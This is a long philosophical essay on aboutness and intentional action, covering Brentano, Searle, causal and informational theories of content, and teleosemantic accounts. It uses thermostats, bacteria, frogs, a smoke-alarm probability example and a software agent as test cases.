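# Aboutness and Intentional Action: When a State Is About the World and When a Change Is Something an Agent Meant to Do

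## What "intentional" means for states and for actions

Aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is the property a state or sign has when it is directed at something other than itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of a thought about a piano and a remark about cigars. An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, such as opening a window because the room is stuffy. Using the adjective "intentional" for both causes a good deal of confusion, since most states with aboutness are not things that anyone does on purpose. A person who believes that it is raining has a state about the weather, but may not have chosen to believe it.

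In both senses, it is hard to say what counts as intentional. A state can be caused by something without being about it. Sunlight fades a curtain, for example, but the fading is not about the sun. An account of aboutness therefore has to explain what a state needs besides a cause. Similarly, many changes happen in and around agents that they never meant to bring about, so an account of intentional action has to explain what makes a change something the agent did, and did on purpose. Philosophers of mind and action have long worked on these questions, which now also arise for AI systems, whose internal states vary with their inputs and whose outputs can alter files and accounts.

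### Brentano's mark of the mental

Franz Brentano brought aboutness into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wanted to establish psychology as a science, so he needed to distinguish its subject matter from that of physics. He proposed that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself" and that no physical phenomenon does. For example, when we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. The thesis now named after him is that aboutness is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and only mental states do.

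Both halves are open to doubt. Pains and moods like anxiety about nothing in particular seem to be counterexamples to "all". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) partly defends "all" by arguing that undirected anxiety is at least directed at oneself, and that two pains that feel exactly alike, except that one seems to be in the left hand and the other in the right, differ in what they are directed at. But the nagging quality of a toothache doesn't seem to be about anything, so there may be more to a pain than what it is about. Books seem to be counterexamples to "only", because their sentences are about things although books have no minds. The usual reply is that a book's aboutness is derived from writers and readers, while the aboutness of their thoughts is original.

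That reply means Brentano's thesis can't be used to test whether a computer has a mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone did find original aboutness in a computer, it would be natural to describe this as finding that the computer had a mind. Anyone unsure whether the computer has a mind will therefore be just as unsure whether it has original aboutness, so a useful test has to appeal to something else.

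### Three odd features of aboutness

People can think about things that do not exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intentionality*). In a 1911 appendix, Brentano noted that for one thing to cause another, both must exist, but for someone to think of something, only the thinker must exist. He suspected that thinking of an object was not strictly a relation and called it "quasi-relational".

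Philosophers often take "intentional inexistence", Brentano's phrase from 1874, to mean the non-existence of things we can think about, such as Pegasus. Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that it means existence *in* the mental act. This applies to every object of thought, Paris as much as Pegasus, because Brentano held at the time that science studies only appearances. On Crane's reading, the problem about Pegasus depends on a commonsense realism that Brentano did not share in 1874. The correction matters mainly for history, since anyone who accepts that realism still faces the problem.

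People can also misrepresent the world. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake is in a state whose content is that there is a snake, and that content is false. A false belief can still be about a real object. Someone who believes that tomatoes are not fruit is wrong, but the belief is still about tomatoes. Some states with aboutness cannot be in error, however. Knowing that Cicero denounced Catiline is surely a state about Cicero, and nobody can know this unless he did. It seems essential that a creature able to get something right can also get it wrong.

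Finally, people think of a thing under one description and not another. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for the planet Venus. Suppose that Ava sees the planet in the evening and believes that Hesperus is shining, but thinks "Phosphorus" names some other planet. She then fails to believe that Phosphorus is shining, although it is the same planet. Kicking is different, because anyone who kicked Lionel Jospin in 2001 kicked the French prime minister, whether or not they knew it. Logicians call the resistance to swapping names "intensionality", with an s, which is a third term to keep apart from the other two. It is a poor test for aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a woman who saw the novelist Romain Gary thereby saw Émile Ajar, who was the same man, whether or not she knew it, so seeing allows substitution. It also notes that statements of natural law resist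 substitution, even though no mind is involved.

Ava's true belief that Jospin is a socialist is a state inside her, but part of what makes it that belief is its connection to Jospin, whom she may never have met. If that is right, someone with a complete description of Ava's brain, and of nothing else, might not be able to tell whom she was thinking of.

### Content, satisfaction and direction of fit

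The philosopher John Searle (1986), in *Minds, Brains and Science*, supplies most of the vocabulary for describing such states. A state has a content, which is what it represents, and a type. A woman can believe that she will leave the room, want to leave it, or intend to leave it, and these three states have the same content but differ in type. Content and type together determine a state's conditions of satisfaction, which are what must happen for the belief to be true, the desire fulfilled or the intention carried out.

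Types of intentional state differ in their direction of fit, which is whether the state is supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to come to match the state. The standard illustration is a shopping list example that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A shopper carries a list through a store, and a detective following him writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket doesn't match them, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper has made a mistake in what he did, which changing his list would not fix. Beliefs and perceptions are like the detective's list, and desires and intentions are like the shopper's.

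Since the words on the two lists can be the same, the direction of fit must come from how people use the lists, and in particular from whether they change the list or the basket when the two disagree. This is helpful when the state belongs to something that cannot be asked, because one can set up a mismatch and watch whether the state or the world changes.

### An intention is a state about a change

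The two senses of "intentional" overlap in intending to do something, which Searle says is just one kind of aboutness, alongside believing, hoping and fearing. An intention is about a change that the agent is to make.

Desires can also be about changes, so something else must set intentions apart. One difference is that an agent who intends something has decided on it. A person can want two incompatible things at once, but she has to choose between them before she can intend either. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts Cohen and Levesque's (1990) definition of intent as "choice with commitment" and adds that an agent who intends an outcome believes it is possible.

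Desires and intentions also differ in whether it matters how they are fulfilled. The philosopher Kissine observes that a desire can be fulfilled by any cause, so a man who wants a glass of water has what he wanted even if a stranger hands it to him. An intention has to cause its own fulfilment. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, sets out Searle's analysis of a person raising an arm, where the intention at work in the movement succeeds only if it causes the arm to go up. Searle calls this "intentional causation", in which the cause represents what it causes. If a friend lifts the arm first, the arm is up but the intention has not been fulfilled.

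Two old experiments show that the intention and the movement in an action can occur separately. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' limbs move by stimulating the motor cortex with an electrode. The patients had not intended to move, and told him that he had caused the movement, not they. William James described a patient with an anaesthetised arm, which someone held still in a dark room. When ordered to raise the arm, the man intended to do so and tried, and was surprised to find afterwards that it had not moved.

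Several philosophers object that Searle puts too much into the content of an intention. If an intention must represent itself as a cause, then anyone who reaches for a cup seems to need thoughts about causation and about her own intentions. If intending did require such thoughts, infants and most animals would never act intentionally, which is hard to believe. Searle keeps the self-reference in the content, but he distinguishes what an intention represents from the terms a theorist uses to describe it. On his view, an agent can have an intention with that content without having the concept of causation or any thought about her own intentions. Pacherie accepts the distinction but finds the answer incomplete without an explanation of how an agent does represent the intended movement.

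Pacherie's own proposal draws on research into movement. Searle distinguishes a prior intention, which an agent forms before acting, from an intention in action, which guides a movement as it happens. A philosopher who gets up and starts pacing while thinking has only an intention in action. Pacherie identifies intentions in action with the motor representations that neuroscientists study. These encode the forces the body must produce and the features of the target that affect the grip, so they represent a shape as graspable with thumb and forefinger rather than as an elongated rectangle. She cites a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects but who, when told to pick them up, shaped her hand correctly for their size. It seems that a state can guide a person's hand to an object, and be about the object's size, even if the person cannot say what the object is.

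Intentions, like Ava's belief, are also sensitive to how things are described. A man walking to Hyde Park is also moving in the general direction of Patagonia and wearing out his shoes, but only going to the park is intentional. Searle thinks the intention with which the man walks determines this.

### The two criteria

With these terms in place it is possible to state two criteria, and the question is whether they draw the lines where they should.

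An entity's state is about an aspect of the world only if it stands in for something that matters to the entity, and is not just an effect of that thing.

According to the *action criterion*, an event is an agent's intentional action if what the agent intended explains the event, and the event resulted from a change in the agent that the agent intended.

The two criteria differ in logical form. The state criterion gives a necessary condition ("only if"), so one clear case of aboutness that fails the condition would refute it. The action criterion gives a sufficient condition ("if"), so an event that meets the condition but that the agent didn't bring about on purpose would refute it. Whether that condition could also be necessary is a separate question.

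Five cases will be useful for testing them:

- A footprint in wet sand, which a passing foot has shaped.
- A thermostat, whose reading follows the temperature of the room while the temperature of the room follows its setting.
- A bacterium that swims towards sugar, guided by an internal chemical state that varies with the sugar around it.
- A person who reaches for a glass of water.
- A software agent that deletes a file in the course of a job it is doing for a user.

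The software agent discussed here runs on a language model, a neural network that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and use tools. As the network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers from the output of the layers before it. These patterns of numbers, called activations, are the natural candidates for states of the model that might be about something.

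The criterion depends mainly on three clauses. One requires the thing represented to be relevant to the entity. "Relevant" might mean only that the entity's processing makes use of it. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a scheme for describing artificial agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, uses a similar sense when it says that "world states" may include conditions relevant to an agent's reasoning and decisions. The thermostat easily satisfies the clause on that reading. "Matters to" suggests something stronger, that things can go well or badly for the entity, and the bacterium has a much better claim to that than the thermostat. Idle thoughts are a problem on either reading, since someone can wonder whether a pharaoh was left-handed even if the answer makes no difference to her life. Perhaps the general capacity for thought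 has to be relevant rather than each thought, but that would revise the criterion. A child's fear of a dragon is also a problem, because the dragon is not an aspect of the world.

Another requirement is that what the agent intended must explain the event. Searle defends a strict version, in which the explanation of an action must have the same content as the state that caused the action. If a person reaches for a glass because she means to drink, "to drink" must appear both in the explanation and in the content of the state that moved her. An explanation of an earthquake also has to represent what happened and why, but nothing with that content caused the earthquake. It is easy to give an explanation of this form for the software agent ("it meant to free up disk space") but much harder to show that any state with that content caused the action.

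The remaining clause requires that an intended change in the agent cause the event. This fits Searle's example of pushing a car, where the intention causes a movement of the body, which in turn causes the car to move. It fits raising an arm less well, because the event is itself the change in the agent. Either an earlier intended change must cause it, and another must cause that one, and so on, or the criterion does not cover the simplest things people do. The clause is also hard to apply to the software agent, whose activations change before it writes out a command and the file disappears. The command is the most likely candidate for an intended change, but one could equally call it the first thing the agent did to the world outside it, and it is far from obvious whether the agent intended any change in its own activations.

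## Why being caused by something is not being about it

The simplest account of aboutness is that a state is about whatever causes it. This is more plausible than the faded curtain suggests. Suppose someone photographs Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe with turning attention from resemblance to causes in this way.

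Effects can also be signs of their causes. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean that the tree reached a certain age. Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and it can't be false. If these spots mean measles, then Colleen has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has them, and thoughts are like sentences in this way. Grice explained speakers' meaning in terms of their intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. This can't explain how thoughts come to be about things, since an intention is already about something. Anyone who hopes to explain thoughts in terms of natural meaning therefore has to show how a relation that excludes error can produce one that allows it.

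### A smoke alarm in numbers

Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits. A fair die has six equally likely outcomes, so a throw involves log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty.

Both fires and burnt toast can set off a kitchen smoke alarm. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance of a fire (unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple) and a 10% chance that someone burns toast, and that the two never happen on the same day. The alarm sounds on 90% of fire days, on 30% of toast days and on no other days. In 1,000 days we should expect 10 fires, 9 of which set off the alarm, and 100 days of burnt toast, 30 of which do. So we should expect the alarm to sound on 39 days, only 9 of which have a fire.

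The mutual information between fire and alarm is

$$I(F;A)=\sum_{f,a} p(f,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,a)}{p(f)\,p(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the four combinations of fire or no fire with alarm or no alarm. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if fire and alarm were independent. The four terms are about 0.0408 (fire, alarm), −0.0033 (fire, silence), −0.0109 (no fire, alarm) and 0.0125 (no fire, silence), which add up to about 0.039 bits. The uncertainty about fire was only 0.081 bits to begin with, so the alarm removes nearly half of it.

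The same calculation works for other things the alarm might be about. Assume the horn sounds when and only when smoke reaches the sensor.

| What the alarm might be about | Chance of it, given the alarm | Chance of the alarm, given it | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.039 |
| Burnt toast | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.077 |
| Fire or burnt toast | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.135 |
| Smoke at the sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.238 |

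If aboutness were a matter of having the most mutual information, fire would come last on this list.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so the fire carries exactly as much information about the alarm as the alarm does about the fire, but nobody thinks a fire is about an alarm. If a red light comes on whenever the horn sounds, the horn shares 0.238 bits with the light, six times what it shares with fire. An alarm wired backwards, so that it is silent exactly when this one sounds, would get the same scores. Correlation doesn't settle direction of fit either, since the temperature of a room with a working thermostat correlates with both the thermostat's reading and its setting.

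Requiring that a state be about one of its causes rules out the red light. But it doesn't rule out anything in the table, or the footprint. If prints appear on a beach exactly when someone has walked there, they are better evidence of walkers than this alarm is of fires.

### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske, the philosopher who did most to base a theory of the mind on information, thought that Shannon's averages were the wrong thing to look at. One can average how much information two messages carry, but if one message is that my grandmother had a stroke and the other that my daughter is getting married, there is no average of *what* they convey. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition from his 1981 book, which applies to single signals. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

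$$\Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid r,k)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid k)<1$$

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. By this standard the alarm doesn't carry the information that there is a fire, because the probability is only 0.23. It carries the information that there is a fire or burnt toast. For someone who already knows that nobody has burnt any toast today, it does carry the information that there is a fire.

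Dretske defends requiring a probability of 1 by arguing that any lower threshold, say 0.9, has odd results. A signal could carry two pieces of information, each with probability 0.91, without carrying their conjunction, whose probability might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of messages even though every link passed it on, since 0.91 × 0.91 is about 0.83. And a person who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't know from the proportions alone that the ball is red.

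Suppes, in *Probability and information*, made this requirement his central objection to Dretske, though he did not think it fatal to the general plan. The obvious worry is that nothing in the world is that reliable. Dretske answers that we always hold some conditions fixed when we ask what we can learn from an instrument. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn to putty, but nobody counts that possibility as noise in the reading. He admits that what we hold fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. I think this concession matters more for explaining aboutness than it first appears, because whether the alarm carries the information that there is a fire then depends on whether someone takes seriously the possibility that burnt toast set it off.

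The definition does capture one feature of thought. Information, like Ava's belief about Hesperus, is sensitive to how things are described, at least where only coincidence links the descriptions. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because its reading depends only on its own room. Similarly, if every sphere in some region happened to be plastic, a state could carry the information that a thing is spherical but not that it is plastic.

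### Misrepresentation: why not "fire or toast"?

By Dretske's definition, information cannot be false. So when toast sets off the alarm, the alarm is correctly indicating "fire or toast" rather than wrongly indicating a fire.

Causal theories of content face what Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. If both *X* and *Y* cause a state, the theory must explain why the state's content is *X*, which makes the cases caused by *Y* mistakes, and not "*X* or *Y*", which makes every case correct. A person who takes a distant fox for a dog has made a mistake, so the content of her state can't be "dog or fox". The problem can also arise where nobody is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. She has no false belief, but the theory still has to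 explain why her thought is about dogs and not about the question that caused it.

Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that a belief can be false even if it has whatever content it positively correlates with, because the correlation need not be perfect. The alarm raises the probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.23, and it can still sound when there is no fire. But it also raises the probability of toast, and of fire or toast, so in this kitchen the theory gives it all three contents.

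A better idea is that the alarm is about whichever candidate makes it most likely to sound. That candidate is fire, which sets off the alarm with probability 0.90, compared with 0.30 for toast and 0.35 for "fire or toast". Robert Rupert proposed a theory of this kind in 1999 for terms that stand for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. It has some strange results. A small child may think of pigs more reliably when she hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when she meets a pig, and the theory would then imply that her thought is about the question.

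Two other repairs restrict which causes count. Stampe counted only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as a kitchen where nobody burns toast. But it's unclear why that kitchen is the normal one, and even if the alarm means fire there, it might mean "fire or toast" in other kitchens. Dretske required the strict correlation only while the state is being learned. A child learns what a bird is from examples and corrections, and if she later calls an airplane a bird, she is misrepresenting it. Fodor objected that the learning period doesn't exclude such mistakes. If an airplane had flown past on the last day of training, it would have set off the same state, so she may as well have learned "bird or airplane". Saying that the teacher meant her to learn about birds doesn't solve the problem, because it explains the child's aboutness by the teacher's.

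### Distance: which link in the chain?

When a fire sets off a smoke alarm, smoke reaches the sensor, the sensor triggers a circuit, and the circuit sounds the horn. Faulty wiring may have started the fire. All of these help cause the alarm to sound, so a causal theory has to explain why the alarm is about the fire and not about the wiring or the smoke at the sensor. The same question arises when a person sees a dog and thinks of it, because the light reaching her retina is also a cause of her thought.

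Theories on which a state represents whichever candidate makes it most likely wrongly pick smoke over fire, because smoke at the sensor makes the alarm certain, while fire makes it only 90% likely. Artiga and Sebastián give a more realistic example from the brain. Suppose a structure in the fusiform face area, a region usually thought to represent faces, responds strongly and selectively to them. Its response will normally depend at least as closely on earlier stages of visual processing, so these theories imply that it represents activity elsewhere in the brain.

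Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, checked how general this is. They tested eight theories that determine a state's content only from causes and probabilities (two of the eight are equivalent), along with 240 combinations of them. The test was lenient: a theory passed if even one suitable assignment of probabilities gave the right content. Some theories passed on the disjunction problem and some on distance, but none passed on both. The only basic theory that can handle distance assigns a state the content that is most probable given that state. It fails on disjunctions because "fire or toast" can never be less probable than "fire". Roche and Sober don't claim to have ruled out every theory of this type, and they think one response has some promise. Still, the obvious fixes for one problem seem to bring back the other.

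### Excess: information is everywhere

Dretske accepts that fingerprints carry information about who held the gun, and starlight about what the star is made of. He thinks that voltmeters and radios have a trace of aboutness, and that people differ from them in how they process and use information. On that view, a footprint is about the foot that made it, but only to a low degree. The state criterion has to distinguish being caused by something from being about it more sharply than this.

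Each signal also carries too much information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. Similarly, a signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, because it is a law of nature that water contains oxygen. Yet a child can think about water for years before she has heard of oxygen. Dretske replies that we can test what she is responding to by showing her things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust.

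That works for oxygen, but some candidates always occur together, as a cow and its parts do. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one philosopher argues that whatever natural relation holds between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows, or brief temporal stages of them. Ava's thoughts of Hesperus and Phosphorus raise a related difficulty. Both trace back to the same planet, so a difference in causes can't easily explain how they differ.

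### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is probably the best known and most developed of the purely causal theories. It starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes set off a person's dog thoughts only because dogs do, whereas dogs would set them off even if foxes never did. Call the mental state D. It means *dog* if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. If anything else actually causes D, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause D only because it does.
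3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link between dogs and D would immediately break the others.

On this account, D means *dog* rather than *dog or fox*. Foxes would not cause D if dogs did not, but dogs would still cause D if foxes did not, so the link from dogs is the basic one. The same reasoning applies to the question about Fido.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food did, but salivation doesn't mean food. The dependence lies in the history of the dogs' training, which doesn't count.

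The smoke alarm fails the second condition, because burnt toast would still set it off if fires stopped producing smoke tomorrow. Nobody would have built the alarm if it weren't for fires, but that is again history, and it involves the builders' intentions. Failing the condition seems to me the right result for a device whose aboutness is derived. Footprints are harder. If only feet ever left such marks, the second condition would hold trivially and footprints would mean feet. Fodor's answer is that meaning is robust. Lancaster University's *Fodor* explains this with a symbol that means *cow* even though things other than cows sometimes cause it. A print that only feet can make isn't robust in this way, so on Fodor's account it doesn't mean feet.

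The objections are mostly about whether human thoughts meet the conditions. D is presumably some event in the brain, and Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that a drug or an electrode could produce it whether or not dogs do. Fodor can partly reply that the word "actually" in the second condition excludes electrodes that nobody has used, but hallucinogens that people do take are harder to dismiss.

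The problem of distance also returns. Suppose that dogs caused D only by way of one particular look. If dogs stopped looking that way, they would no longer cause D, but the look still would, so D would mean the look. Fodor can reply that there are many ways to recognise a dog and that D doesn't depend on any one of them. But then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, there may be no basic link. D would survive the loss of any single look or bark, and each look or bark would still cause D if dogs lost it. If there is no basic link, the theory gives D no meaning. Indistinguishable kinds cause similar trouble. When nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite, neither could cause a thought unless the other could, so the dependence ran both ways.

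A deeper worry is why the dependence should exist. If D is just a neurochemical event, it is odd that foxes can cause it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that D means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this uses the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor can reply that he needs only the dependence itself, whatever produces it, and that he is offering only a sufficient condition, so anything that met his conditions would have content. The second point also protects him from the objection that we can think about abstract objects, such as the addition function, which cause nothing. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* counters that hypothetical cases aren't enough, and that one has to check whether the laws governing actual thinkers stand in these relations. That seems correct, because a sufficient condition that no human thought meets can't explain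 why any human thought is about anything.

### What a further condition has to supply

All of these theories appeal to the causes of a state. They don't give a reason for treating some of those causes as the ones the state is supposed to respond to, and that reason can't depend on someone already knowing what the state means. If a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is to count as a false alarm, something must make fire, rather than smoke at the sensor, what the alarm is supposed to respond to.

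The alarm's state is about fire rather than smoke at the sensor because people install alarms to get out of burning houses, and smoke matters to them only as a sign of fire. This explanation depends on what happens after the horn sounds and what the householders could lose, neither of which is in the table of probabilities. Both parts of the state criterion, standing in for something and mattering to the entity, support it. No one uses the bacterium this way, so if its chemical state is about sugar, the reason must come from the bacterium itself or its history. Dretske came to use a state's function to explain what the state is about, which raises the question of where functions come from.

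## Aboutness from function: what a state is for

A thing can have a function without performing it. A stopped heart is still for pumping blood, and a smoke alarm with a flat battery is still for warning of fires. Functions therefore allow for error. If a state has the function of indicating sugar and occurs when there is no sugar, it misrepresents the world. Philosophers call theories that explain aboutness this way teleosemantic.

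The function can't come from someone's thoughts, or the explanation would be circular. People gave the smoke alarm its function, but nobody gave hearts theirs. On the etiological theory, which most teleosemanticists accept, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Every heart that pumped also thumped, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Saying that a heart is "supposed" to pump, in this sense, is a claim about its history, not about what would be good.

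The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed philosophical defence of this idea, in the 1970s. Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z is a result of X being there, and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad, because if a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through him, but that is not its function. Later versions therefore define function by selection, and some count only recent selection, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Many also count learning as a kind of selection, and training may give a neural network functions in a similar way.

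### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

From 1986 on, Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Roughly, a state represents sugar if it came to control some movement, through evolution or learning, because it indicated sugar.

Dretske himself found a difficult case. Oxygen kills some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. These pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat also leads down to sediment without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. Whether this apparent mistake is a real one depends on the magnetosomes' function. Selection favoured magnetosomes both for lining up with the magnetic field and for leading bacteria away from oxygen, because they did the second by doing the first. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local field, the bacteria have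 made no mistake.

This is the problem of distance again, with functions in place of causes. Dretske answered that a creature can represent the distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. If a creature has a fixed set of cues, we can always say that its state is for indicating "one of these cues", but we can't list the cues if the set is open-ended. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so each creature's list is finite. The requirement also seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses. By 1988 Dretske had dropped it as a condition on having content, which left him without an answer for innate states.

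### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory looks at what happens after a state occurs, and distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that uses it. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* applies this distinction to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervets run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Each call represents the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive. A leopard alarm is false if there is no leopard, whatever caused the first monkey to call.

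Millikan's theory identifies a state's content by what had to be true for the users' response to help them survive and reproduce on the past occasions when it did. She calls this a Normal condition, with a capital letter because it need not be common. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of sperm. Very few ever fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs explains why sperm exist. A state can therefore represent danger even if most of its occurrences have been false alarms, which Dretske's strict definition of indicating would not allow.

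The contents can be specific. Honeybees that have found nectar return to the hive and dance, and the direction and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, because bees responding to such a dance found nectar only if it was there. Gravity also had to be present, but it doesn't vary between dances, so Millikan can leave it out of the content.

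She concludes that the bacteria's magnetosome represents the direction of less oxygen. The system that moves the bacterium needs that direction to do its job, and it doesn't matter whether the magnet points to magnetic north or to the North Star. The bar magnet therefore does cause a misrepresentation.

A frog will flick its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving, including lead pellets that someone rolls past it. Snapping benefited ancestral frogs only when they caught food. So, according to Millikan, the state in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap means that there is food in front of the frog, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food.

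One objection is that this makes contents too rich. Frogs gained nothing from swallowing infected flies, or from snapping while a crow stood nearby. It is hard to see why the content should include food but not "uninfected, with no crow nearby".

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an imaginary colour-blind species, is more troubling. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that time, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will walk straight up to it. Millikan replies that what a state represents can differ from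 what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise couldn't represent something as food, since it can't see whether something is nutritious.

Papineau starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and a belief's content is whatever must be true for the action it prompts to satisfy the desire. If someone goes to the fridge because she wants food, the belief that prompts her is that there is food in it. This theory has trouble with new desires. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, so the first person to want it would have a desire with no history of selection. Papineau can reply that concepts get their content from their role in older beliefs and desires, and that people recombine them to form new desires. But then it is unclear why the desire for food shouldn't also get its content from the concepts that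 make it up.

### What the producer responds to

Karen Neander returns to the producer. She argues that sensory systems have response functions, meaning that selection favoured them for going into a certain state when a certain thing caused them to. A state R then represents C, and not some nearer link in the causal chain, if:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to a nearer link, that was because responding to the nearer link was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

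The second clause deals with whether a state is about a distant object or something nearer, such as the light coming off it. A frog's eye responds to a passing object by responding to that light, and not the other way around, so the state is about the object.

The first clause excludes food. No frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to how nutritious something is, and selection can't favour a system for a sensitivity it never had. The frog's state therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Frogs can still make errors. Those with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which don't fit that description. On the same reasoning, the kimu's state means red, and the magnetosome, if it represents anything, represents the direction of the magnetic field, which it does correctly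 even near a bar magnet.

Fodor took the frog to show that functions can't settle content. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as adaptive as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, so it can separate two properties that always occur together, as when it favours hearts for pumping blood and not for the thumping sound they make. This is right but doesn't help much with the frog, because both properties played a causal role. Frogs got fed by responding to small dark moving things. Functions generally have this layered structure. A gene in antelopes might spread because it alters haemoglobin, which improves oxygen uptake, which lets the animals graze on higher ground, which makes them healthier. The gene is for all of these effects. Millikan and Neander both have to add a rule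 for choosing one layer, and their rules give different answers.

Neander's rule fits the science of vision better, since researchers generally hold that visual systems represent surface features before hidden properties such as being edible. Millikan's rule better fits the thought that a frog full of lead pellets has made a mistake. Perhaps the frog's state has no content precise enough to decide between the two rules. Dennett and Papineau both accept indeterminacy in creatures this simple. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees that it is often unclear what selection favoured, although she thinks the unclarity is local and fairly limited. A person can believe that something is small and dark without believing that it is food, and will act differently on the two beliefs. A frog with a single state that triggers a single response cannot show such a difference, so the theories'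 disagreement about it may not matter much.

### Success and failure at a task

Millikan's account requires each state to have a user. In the bees and the vervets, the user is another animal. But in a brain, signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between areas, and often no single part takes in representations and produces behaviour. Shea therefore drops the requirement for a user and asks what the whole system achieves.

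His account depends on task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if something has stabilised it. Stabilisation can happen naturally in three ways: producing the outcome helped the system's ancestors in natural selection, feedback reinforced it in learning, or it helped the organism itself to survive. Deliberate design also gives a system task functions, but the resulting content is derived. A state's content comes from the correlations (or in some cases map-like correspondences) between the state and the world that explain how the system performs its task.

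Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. To put numbers on it, suppose there is a charger 10 metres from the start. An internal value *r* tracks the machine's distance from the start. Another, *t*, changes at random from time to time until the machine happens to stop at the charger, after which *t* stays at 10. The machine calculates

$$\delta = t - r$$

and drives until δ is zero. It now reaches the charger from either side, and does so again if someone pushes it away. Because learning has stabilised this outcome, reaching the charger is a task function. The machine succeeds because *r* correctly represents where it is. If a fault makes *r* read 3 metres too high, δ falls to zero at the 7-metre mark and the machine stops short of the charger. It has failed, and the explanation is that *r* misrepresented its position.

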